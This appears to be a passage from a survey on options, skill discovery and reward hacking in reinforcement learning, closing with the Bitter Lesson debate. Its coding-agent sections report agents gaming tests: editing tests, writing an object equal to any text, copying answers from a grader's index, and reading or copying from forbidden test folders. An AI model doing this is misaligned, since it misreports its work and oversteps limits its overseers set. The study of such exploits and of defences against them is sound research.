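In a building with four rooms, the first options led to individual rooms, and only the fifth ended at a doorway. Machado and colleagues measured how long a learner choosing at random would take to get from one cell to another. The first few options made the journey longer than with single steps alone, but a larger set made it much shorter. Options that led only to doorways also made the journey longer, because the learner kept walking between rooms and rarely reached the corners.

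This method is meant to help a learner explore, but it needs experience of the environment before it can find the environment's structure. Klissarov and Machado avoid this problem in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) by repeating a cycle. Early experience gives rough features, the features give options, and the options lead to new experience that improves the features. Their learner used these options only to explore and did not estimate each option's value for the task.

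### Wayfarer

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, took that further step. Their system, Wayfarer, discovers options while learning to play, from a single copy of the game. It trains three networks at the same time:

- The representation network learns six slow features from the screen. The first is constant, so the system discards it.
- The skill network learns a pair of options for each of the other five features, one that raises the feature and one that lowers it.
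- The main network estimates the value of the 18 joystick actions and the ten options under the game's own reward, and picks the highest.

An option has a one in five chance of ending after each decision, so on average it lasts five decisions, or a third of a second of play.

Slow features can mislead the learner, because some things change slowly whatever the player does. In Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, the slowest feature at first followed the two slowest cars. An option based on it would have earned reward as the traffic moved past. Lintunen and Machado therefore made the representation network also predict which action the player took, given one screen and another from a few steps later, which requires the network to represent what the player controls. The slowest feature then followed the player's position on the road. The main network processes the screen separately,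 so it can still use information about the cars.

The options keep changing as the features improve, so an option that was useful earlier may later behave differently. To handle this, Wayfarer records the option itself for the step on which the main network starts it, and the joystick action the option chose for each later step. The main network learns from both kinds of record, so it gradually learns to reproduce useful stretches of behaviour with single actions.

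In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, the main network favoured options shortly after it discovered a new room and single actions once it had more experience there. The options were a temporary aid, and the final policy did not have to share their limitations.

The table gives the median score over several runs on ten games that were especially hard for earlier learners. Wayfarer uses components from Rainbow and IQN, neither of which uses options. DreamerV3 trains inside a learned model and gathers experience from several copies of the game at once.

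| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
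| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

Wayfarer's largest gains over Rainbow and IQN were in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where a player has to travel a long way between rewards. It did much worse than both in Beam Rider, a shooting game, and scored below random play (−17,098) in Skiing. Rainbow and IQN played under settings that may have been easier, such as a smaller choice of actions and information about lost lives.

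A better test of the options is to remove only them from the system. In three runs per game, each half as long, the median score relative to human play was 2.51 times as high with the options as without them, and the mean was 1.21 times as high. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the game. Removing the filter for what the player controls also lowered the overall results.

A version that used options only for exploration did about as well on the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. That version also replaced Wayfarer's usual way of adding randomness. When both versions used the same simple randomness, learning the options' values seemed to help only slightly, so much of the gap may have come from the change in randomness.

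Lintunen and Machado also let some options run without stopping, to see what they had learned. In Private Eye, one option guided the detective through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. Early in training, it found a gun that takes about 600 correct single actions to reach. Options from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge climbed down ladders and avoided skulls in rooms the learner had never seen.

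In Pitfall!, the options crossed a deadly puddle and climbed out of holes, but Wayfarer never scored above zero. The learner had useful skills but didn't find the treasure, so it had no positive reward from which to learn how to use them.

The main network received only the game's reward, so a poorly chosen feature could not make useless behaviour look valuable there. It could only produce a useless option, which the main network could learn to ignore. A parent task gives the same protection against a bad bonus inside a subtask. Lintunen and Machado still chose the number of features, the average length of the options and the rule that good options affect things that change slowly and that the player can control. They used the same settings for all ten games.

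### Distances, examples and symmetry

The distance measure can exclude behaviours the designer wants. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, point out that walking is repetitive. If a humanoid's state describes everything relative to its own body, the state is the same after a full stride as before it, so METRA's total reward for the stride is zero.

The humanoid could also observe its position in the room, which changes as it walks. Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the camera could show where their image-based walkers were. But Rho and colleagues found that such extra information dominated the learned space in their system, and the policy concentrated on changing its position or the time instead of moving in a meaningful way.

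Their simulated humanoid had 69 numbers to control, and both DIAYN and METRA produced disorganised movements. Rho and colleagues therefore supplied 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before any practice, a network learned to assign each recording its own direction z. The learner then received a DIAYN-style reward that, apart from a constant, was

κ × μ(s) · z

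where μ(s) is the direction the network assigns to the current state and κ is a fixed number. If z is the direction of a recording, this rewards imitation. With other values of z, the learner has to find new behaviour related to the recordings.

From a single recording of sidestepping to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. It could then reach goals in many positions while still sidestepping. A comparison method based on imitation also reached the goals, but it ignored the command to sidestep and ran forwards. The recordings play a similar role to a reference policy, since they narrow the learner's search to the small part of a huge space that contains sensible movements.

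Designers can also build in symmetry. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, made a METRA-style learner treat a movement and its rotated copies as the same skill in different directions. They proved that this doesn't lower the best achievable value of the discovery objective if the environment, the starting states, the choice of skills and the distance all have the same symmetry. A slope or a wall on one side would break that symmetry. In simulated walking tasks, the learner explored more of the space and learned later tasks more efficiently.

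### Skills on a real robot

Skills for robots must also be safe, but objectives based on identifiability or distance do not penalise falling over. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a robot discovered simple walking skills directly on hardware, though its movements had unwanted quirks. Other projects used hand-written rewards, or examples of good and bad behaviour, to make the skills usable.

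Cathomen and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation and then ran the skills on the real machine. They split its state into parts, such as position, turning speed, height and tilt, and gave each part its own skill label and discovery method. The reward was

sum of λᵢ × (discovery reward for part i) + λ × (style reward) + (penalties)

The style reward favoured a stable posture, such as standing still. The penalties discouraged high torques, fast joint movements and violations of joint limits. The weights λ varied at random during training, and the policy could observe them. The robot therefore learned to behave well under many combinations of weights, and an operator could later choose how much style mattered.

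The style reward is a shaped reward for how to stand. With it, the robot's thighs made forbidden contact in 0.03% of steps, compared with 4.04% without it. The style reward has a separate weight, and the robot also practises with that weight turned down, which reduces the distortion the reward causes.

The choice of method for each part had a large effect. METRA spread the robot's positions more than six times as widely as DIAYN, while DIAYN produced more varied turning. The table shows results for a second policy that used the skills to reach goals on simulated rough ground. The hand-tuned controller followed commands for walking speed. The skills in every row except the first two were trained with the same style reward and penalties.

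| What the second policy controlled | Reached the goal (%) | Hit its body (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions directly | 0.4 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Hand-tuned walking controller | 87.1 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| DIAYN skills for position and turning | 3.9 | 0.1 | 96.0 |
| METRA skills for position and turning | 9.0 | 59.3 | 31.7 |
| METRA skills for position, DIAYN for turning | 79.7 | 1.2 | 19.1 |

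The best set of discovered skills came within 7 points of the hand-tuned controller, and this gap may be due to chance because results varied so much. But the same discovery methods were almost useless when the designers assigned them to the wrong parts of the state.

Symmetry had smaller effects here than in the work by Chang and colleagues. Training on mirrored copies of the robot's experience did not speed up learning or raise the scores, but it made the robot turn equally well in both directions, which made the skills easier for a person to command. When the researchers wanted the robot to use its feet individually, the robot trained without mirroring learned to lift only one of the four, and mirroring prevented this.

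An operator could make the real robot walk, turn, crouch and tilt, and combine these movements, without further training. The designers did not have to write a separate reward for each movement, but they had already listed position, turning, height and tilt as the things that should vary, so they had specified much of the result. They also chose the discovery methods, the safe posture and the penalties. On this evidence, discovery has replaced some of the work of writing individual walking behaviours, but little of the work of deciding what a robot should be able to do and how to keep it safe.

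Discovery also helped least with tasks that are harder to specify by hand. When Cathomen and colleagues added the position of a box to the list in simulation, the robot seldom learned to walk up to the box before trying to move it, and the pushing skills it found often relied on ramming. The robot explored among scattered obstacles but never learned to avoid them without a reward for doing so.

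## Does built-in structure stop a learner from exploiting its reward?

Skills, controllers and tools change which behaviours a learner can easily produce, but the reward still determines which of them it settles on. That reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. If it ranks a useless behaviour above a useful one, the designer can either correct the reward or prevent the learner from producing the useless behaviour. Prevention works only if the reward ranks the remaining behaviours without serious errors.

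### Rewards that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this question precise. They call two rewards hackable if the learner has a pair of policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a learner that raises its proxy return can never lower its true return. One reward may still treat two policies as equal when the other prefers one of them.

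In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Choice that the two rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
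| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

The last two rows have the same proxy, which counts rooms. It is unhackable when the kitchen is worth 2 but hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together. A designer can't tell which case applies from the proxy alone.

Requiring the robot to include the kitchen whenever it cleans two rooms would fix the problem in the last row. The robot could no longer choose the attic and bedroom, and the two rewards would never rank any two of the remaining options in opposite orders. To write this rule, the designer has to know that the kitchen matters more than the other rooms combined, but doesn't need to know by how much.

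### Continuous choices

So far the robot has had only eight fixed plans. Suppose it can also choose how often to clean each room, and that the proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, as in the first row of the table. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, averages 1 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days averages 1.9 under the true reward and 0.9 under the proxy. The proxy reward is higher for the worse robot, so these two rewards, which were unhackable for the eight plans, are hackable once the robot can randomise.

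Narrowing the range of probabilities doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the robot must clean each room on between 50% and 60% of days. It could clean the attic on 60% of days and the other rooms on 50%, for a true return of 1.6 and a proxy return of 1.1. Or it could clean the attic on 55%, the bedroom on 50% and the kitchen on 60%, for a true return of 1.65 and a proxy return of 1.05. The worse option again has the higher proxy return.

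Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If somewhere in the permitted set the learner can adjust all its probabilities slightly in any direction, then some small adjustment raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, unless the two rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also applies if the learner only considers policies whose proxy return is close to the best, or policies that take one favoured action at least 99% of the time.

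Removing an action altogether still lets the learner randomise among the others, so the same result applies to the smaller problem. For example, banning the can-collecting robot from its charger protected its best behaviour, but the two rewards still ranked some of its worse behaviours differently.

A narrow range does limit the damage. In the example, the true return always lies between 1.5 and 1.8, so the robot can't lose more than 0.3 through errors in the proxy. In general, if Π′ is the permitted set,

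loss caused by the proxy ≤ (highest J in Π′) − (lowest J in Π′)

The restriction itself causes a further loss of 1.2, compared with a robot that could clean every room every day and would earn 3. This is four times the largest loss that the proxy could still cause.

### Finite sets and a robot without stairs

The result is more encouraging when the learner has only finitely many policies, as it does in a finite environment if it can't randomise. Skalse and colleagues proved that, as long as at least two of those policies behave differently, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent or constant. The proof gradually changes the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. Suppose the robot can clean only one room, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the proxy's reward for the attic rises from 1, the order stays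 the same until the attic ties with the bedroom at 1.5. The proxy is still unhackable there because it hasn't reversed any pair. At 1.6 it is hackable because it ranks the attic above the bedroom.

So the theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may be the one with 1.6. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking every real learner has a finite set of policies. If there are billions of them, the guaranteed proxy might differ from the true reward only by treating two nearly identical policies as equal.

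A restriction can even make a harmless error in the proxy harmful. In the room-counting example, a robot that can go anywhere cleans all three rooms, which is best under both the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the designer then bars it from using the stairs, so it has to choose between the kitchen, worth 3, and the attic and bedroom upstairs, worth 2.5 in total. It chooses the upstairs rooms because the proxy counts two rooms there. The proxy was just as wrong before the ban, but the error didn't matter while the robot could follow a plan that was best under both rewards.

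The definition of hackability is strict. One misordered pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even though a learner may never come across that pair in training. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing reward that undervalues solving climate change, which hardly matters because a learner is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that designers who optimise a reward must limit the set of policies or the optimisation to prevent hacking.

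### Coarser steering

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested one such limit in a traffic simulation. The learner controlled some of the cars, observed the positions and speeds of those cars and their neighbours, and chose how hard each of its cars should accelerate or brake. The researchers kept the size of the learner's neural network fixed and rounded every acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. For example, a command of 0.7 becomes 1 when ε = 1 but stays at 0.7 when ε = 0.1.

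As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. Every multiple of 1 is also a multiple of 0.5, so a learner with finer steps could still have driven as it did with coarse ones. Instead, it used the extra freedom in ways that barely changed the proxy reward but made traffic worse.

This is one experiment in one simulation, and the cause may be specific to it. The true reward penalised acceleration as well as long journeys. Coarse rounding turns a command of 0.4 into zero, so it may have helped because it happened to remove many small accelerations that the proxy didn't discourage enough.

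Other results from Pan and colleagues count against a general rule that fewer actions mean less hacking. Their pandemic learner had only three actions: tighten restrictions by one level, loosen them by one level, or leave them alone. Its proxy reward left out the political damage from restrictions. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, and they earned a lower true reward than smaller networks. In traffic, too, only the larger networks learned to raise the average speed by parking cars on the slip roads. In both cases, the true reward had been protected by the smaller networks' limited ability to exploit the proxy.

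Later studies with these simulations tried other remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised departures from a reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, corrected the proxy reward and left the learner unconstrained. Their method collects judgements of whether the learner's behaviour or a reference policy's is better, and uses them to learn a term that is added to the proxy. This term mainly lowers the reward for steps that the proxy had overvalued. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the judgements came from a simulated judge.

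### Hiding the tests from a programmer

Coding agents offer a more direct test because researchers can often identify the exploit and remove the access it needs. An agent that must make a program pass its tests can repair the program, change the tests, or write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the task description, so every pass counts as cheating. In one version, built from 349 real repair tasks, the tests also contradicted each other. The agents had instructions not to modify tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

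When the agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero. This is unsurprising, because an agent that can't see a faulty test has little chance of guessing which wrong answer will pass it. But hiding the tests also lowered the agents' success on the original, solvable tasks.

Part of this loss comes from tests that require something missing from the task description. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified in which the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never gives that name, so many valid solutions fail. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured a milder form of the effect in agents given a series of requests for the same project. Leaving the tests from earlier requests visible raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable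 5 by 4 to 5 points. These tests showed an agent when it had broken something that used to work, and revealed names that the next request assumed.

In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and let their honest performance recover, but other kinds of cheating continued. The benefit depended on the model. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, so removing that action blocked most of it. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, which let it pass two tests that required different results. Read-only access can't prevent this kind of cheating, because it happens in the code the agent is supposed to write.

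### Locking up the answers

Unlike the impossible tasks, which had no honest solution, the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) could be solved either honestly or by a shortcut. Thaman studied 13 models on them. In one task, the agent had to search a large log file for certain events, which took about eight steps when done honestly. o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found an index that belonged to the grading program and already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. After Thaman removed that folder from the agent's reach, the same model solved the task honestly.

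Restricting file access in this way lowered the share of attempts with an exploit from 6.5% to about 4.1%. Thaman also protected the files used for grading, checked each step separately, made the format requirements stricter and randomly varied the intermediate results. Together, all these changes reduced the share to 0.8%. Some of them improved the scoring, so the full reduction can't be attributed to restrictions alone. Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, which shows that closing off shortcuts need not make it harder to complete tasks legitimately.

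How often a model cheats also depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, and exploits became more common in all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be certain on its own. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Those versions had no honest solution at any difficulty, and an agent still had to understand the code well enough to fool the tests.

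Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating by adding an action that let the agent request human help and end the attempt at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Earlier instructions had told the agents to stop when they found a faulty test, but the harness kept sending them back to try again. Like the robot that couldn't use the stairs, these agents had lacked a good option.

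An agent that is told not to do something can still do it. Stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on a set of short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the repair tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) shows how agents can interpret such rules. GLM-5.2 was told not to read a folder containing the tests and solution. It had already run the files when it reasoned that running them might still be allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the grading program's input file out of the forbidden folder. A designer who removes access to the folder doesn't have to anticipate these interpretations.

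### Exploits made of permitted actions

Removing a learner's access to something can prevent an exploit when the exploit needs it and the intended task does not. For example, a Tetris program that can press "pause" can avoid losing by pausing just before the last block lands. The designer can remove the pause button without making the program any worse at Tetris, but must first realize that the program could exploit it.

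Other exploits use the same actions that the task requires. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from researchers of surprising behaviour. In one, a team of learners fought battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of these units had shields that grow back, so the learners repeatedly damaged the shields and let them recover instead of destroying the units. The learners needed the same attacks and movements to win battles, so no useful ban on either would have prevented the exploit.

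The designers corrected that flaw, and later learners broke the simulator. Most of the coding experiments tested finished models, which limits what they show about training. A finished model that finds one shortcut closed may do the task as intended. During training, a learner that stumbles on any remaining shortcut is rewarded for it and uses it more often, so closing nine out of ten shortcuts may only delay the exploitation.

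A learner can also exploit a fault in the environment that no list of actions would reveal. Pan and colleagues rewarded learners in the game Riverraid for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible. The learners had 18 ordinary actions for flying and shooting, but some found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them collect the reward without moving.

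### When the fence has a gap

Software can also allow actions that its designer did not intend. The log-search agent was supposed to have access to the log but not the grader's index, yet both were in a folder it could read. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that some agents looked up existing fixes in a project's saved history or on the web. In 2026, Anthropic reported that some test environments meant to be isolated had been connected to the internet by mistake.

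A rule in the design document gives no protection in these cases, so the designer has to test the boundary itself, for example by checking every file, network connection and program the agent can reach. The list of actions is little help. For an agent with a command shell, the only action listed may be "run a command", and its effects depend on everything else on the computer.

### Do the reward and the limits specify the task together?

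One response to these cases is that a reward alone doesn't fully describe a task. A learner looks for the behaviour with the highest proxy return that its environment allows, so the same reward can be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another. Dharna and colleagues make this point about the racing boat that circled to hit the same targets. The boat would probably not have learned to circle without a lagoon to turn in, or with the targets in slightly different places. They conclude that designers have to judge a reward function together with the whole environment.

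On this view, a wrong proxy can still be part of a correct specification. For example, the cleaning robot's room-counting reward is wrong by itself, but it gives an acceptable ranking of the plans that the kitchen rule permits. The base controller that kept a plug aligned with its socket did something similar for the reward based on camera images.

The argument correctly describes what determines a learner's behaviour, but it is less promising as a design method, because a combined specification depends on facts about the environment that may change. If the kitchen becomes less important than the other rooms, the rule about including it may exclude a good plan. If someone adds a file with the answers to the agent's folder, the same reward and list of tools allow an exploit. The designer therefore has to recheck the combination after each such change, even if the reward stays the same.

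A list of permitted actions excludes actions the designer never thought of, which a list of banned actions can't do. But neither list does much to restrict sequences of actions, and the bicycle, boat and StarCraft learners all exploited their rewards through sequences of acceptable actions. Correcting the reward is the more natural remedy in these cases. Rewarding the StarCraft learners for destroying units instead of damaging shields would have removed the incentive directly.

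The evidence for limits is strongest when they protect the measurement, as hidden tests and locked grading files do. Those limits contain almost no knowledge of how to repair a program. There is much less evidence that structure meant to help a learner, such as macro-actions or movement primitives, also protects against a bad proxy. The traffic experiment shows only that coarse control can have this effect. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

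## Is hand-built structure overtaken by learning and scale?

Structure that helps a learner now may hold it back later, because no amount of training lets it reach better solutions that the structure rules out. Richard Sutton, whose textbook advises designers to keep solution knowledge out of the reward, has argued that AI research as a whole follows this pattern.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases the argument on four observations about seventy years of research:

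1. Researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into their programs.
2. At first this always helps, and it is satisfying to do.
3. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder it.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. The amount available hardly changes during a single project, so human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available to methods that can use it.

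The evidence that learning and scale overtake hand-built structure comes from four fields. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs succeeded in a similar way twenty years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

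Sutton credits search and learning, rather than bigger models, because these two methods can keep using extra computation. The 1997 chess victory relied mainly on search, and learning played only a small part. Sutton also wants designers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, which would rule out robot policies with matching left and right sides.

Four successes don't show how often built-in knowledge has lasted. The third observation also applies most clearly to knowledge that the learner can't overrule. A starting policy or an initial value estimate doesn't restrict which policies the learner can reach, so it need not cause a plateau. Sutton accepts that human knowledge and computation can work together in principle, but thinks they rarely do in practice, because working on one takes time from the other and researchers grow attached to their own approach.

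### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people still design the networks. Image networks use convolution, which applies the same detector at every position, so the network doesn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Sutton also notes in his essay that modern vision networks keep convolution.

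Brooks's second example was a network that classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting, but the network had no built-in way of doing this. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach it, though Brooks considers that just another way of building knowledge in.

Brooks also questions whether computation will keep getting cheaper. Some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Suppose that built-in structure lets a learner reach some standard with a hundredth of the computation. Computation has to double between six and seven times to cancel that advantage, which takes less than 7 years at one doubling a year, but about 130 years at one every twenty years. Laboratories can also buy more chips and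 invent better algorithms, so the advantage may disappear much sooner. Brooks argues more broadly that designers should compare the total cost of each solution, including electricity and human work.

Convolution is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because it contains no knowledge of stop signs and makes a general learning method more efficient. But if such structure is acceptable, the disagreement is about which structure to build in and how specific it should be.

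### Positions from 2025 onwards

Chess, Go, speech and image labelling all have plentiful data and a clear measure of success. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (August 2025), Breunig argued that many organisations can provide neither. He also cites the chess program Stockfish, whose developers replaced its hand-written method of judging positions with a neural network. The network was hundreds of times smaller than that of Leela, a rival that had learned by playing itself. Stockfish kept its highly engineered search and overtook Leela. The switch to a neural network supports Sutton's case for learning, and search is the other method Sutton's essay recommends. But Stockfish used a smaller network and more engineering than Leela.

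Language models are a harder case because they use enormous amounts of computation to absorb what people have written. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel suggested to Sutton that copying people gives a model a reasonable starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this isn't a bad way to start in principle, but that in practice researchers get locked into human knowledge and lose to methods that scale better. The Minecraft agent's dependence on human videos supports Patel's view in the short term, but it does not test Sutton's longer-term prediction.

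In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They showed how far a method can go when it scales with computation, but the finite supply of human text may eventually limit them. Sutton also said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that the lesson calls for sophisticated algorithms as long as they scale.

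Sutton's own proposal still contains structure. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that continually creates its own abstractions of states and time. The agent would still use options, but it would invent them itself, as Wayfarer does in Atari games.

Doubts about scale don't necessarily favour hand-built structure. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He expected a new age of research, which could just as well produce a better general learning method.

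### Scripts that stayed in Dota 2

A direct test of the lesson would be to remove a piece of structure and measure the effect. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The designers removed some of the system's structure and kept the rest.

People play Dota 2 with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI Five instead picked an action, such as "attack" or a particular spell, and then picked which of the next four frames to act on, which of 189 units to target, and which of 81 nearby points to aim at. With up to 30 actions, this allows 30 × 4 × 189 × 81, or about 1.8 million, combinations. Hand-written filters hid actions that couldn't work at that moment, such as a spell that was still recharging. In two games against a professional team, the average number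 of available combinations was between 8,000 and 80,000, depending on the hero.

At the start of the project, scripts made most of the decisions, and the researchers gradually handed these over to the learner. Each transfer raised the level the agent could reach, but it took engineering work and could disrupt learning. Sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use a new action, so it never found the rare situations in which the action would have helped.

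The four scripts that remained at the end chose which abilities to improve, which items to buy, which items to keep ready for use, and where to send the courier that carries items to the heroes. The researchers believed the agent could have become stronger without them, but they kept the scripts because it was already superhuman. Nobody measured how much the scripts weakened the agent, but evidently it was not enough to stop the agent from beating people, which was the purpose of the project.

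In a small-scale experiment, the team removed some solution knowledge from the reward by turning off the partial rewards for things like collecting gold and killing enemies. The agent still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, but it needed far more experience. Extra experience could therefore replace some of the guidance, as Sutton would expect.

The Minecraft agent shows that raw mouse and keyboard controls can also work when an agent has many human examples to copy. The two projects used different games, so comparing them doesn't show how much the choice of interface helped or hurt either agent.

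### Learned balance and a fixed library

The clearest recent case of a learned controller replacing an engineered one is the humanoid robot described in *Introducing Helix 02*, by the robot's maker, Figure. The company says one neural network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The network has 10 million parameters and handles balance and coordination, sending commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It learned in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

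Engineers still divided the controller into three layers. A second network, above the one for balance, turns camera images and touch data into joint targets 200 times a second, and a third interprets language and sets goals. The human recordings also give the robot a model of natural movement, so Figure didn't have to write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching.

Figure reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions. It gives no result for the old code on the same task, so the effect of replacing it is unknown. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic and that the company published neither error rates nor the number of attempts.

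A learned controller can itself become a restriction if other software can only call it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that program physical machines, describes ELEVATE, a system in which a coding agent writes programs for a four-legged robot with an arm. When repeated failures suggest that the robot lacks a skill, the agent writes a reward and a training schedule and trains a new controller in simulation. On five tasks that the original controller could not do, ELEVATE succeeded at least 98% of the time, while agents with a fixed library of controllers failed. ELEVATE may have used more computation, and its designers supplied templates for the training.

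### Programming robots with fewer ready-made functions

Coding agents allow cleaner comparisons, because researchers can remove functions from the agent's library without changing the robot or the task. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. In the easiest version, the models could call high-level functions and were given the exact location of every object. In the hardest, they had to combine image segmentation, geometry and inverse kinematics themselves, without examples.

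Average success fell each time the researchers removed help. In the hardest version, no model matched the human-written programs' 88.5% success rate in a single attempt. But when Gemini 3 Pro could see what its code had done and write more, it did better with low-level functions than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones. The extra computation during the task made up for the missing high-level functions.

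Fu and colleagues then collected nine helper functions from the models' own successful programs. An agent that used these functions, made repeated attempts and generated several candidate programs at each turn equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. Even the low-level functions included networks for finding objects and solvers for moving the arm. *CodeActionBench* (2026) also withheld specialist perception and grasping outputs. Nine combinations of model and harness had success rates between 2.7% and 73.3% on its 25 simulated tasks.

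Stronger models seem to need less of this help. Li and colleagues describe OpenRUA, which gives a coding agent little more than a terminal, access to the robot's sensors and motors, and some documentation and starter scripts. With Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on the benchmark from *CaP-X*. On a harder set of tasks, it succeeded 72.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 24.0% with the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.

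The survey also reports a study that tested both effects with one library of 250 skills. Skills chosen for each task raised a weak model's success rate from 11% to 63%. In a separate run, restricting the strongest model to the skills lowered its success rate from 92% to 61%. This drop shows the harm of barring a capable model from writing its own code, not of merely offering it the skills. A similar restriction hurt the learner that had only options in the four-room building.

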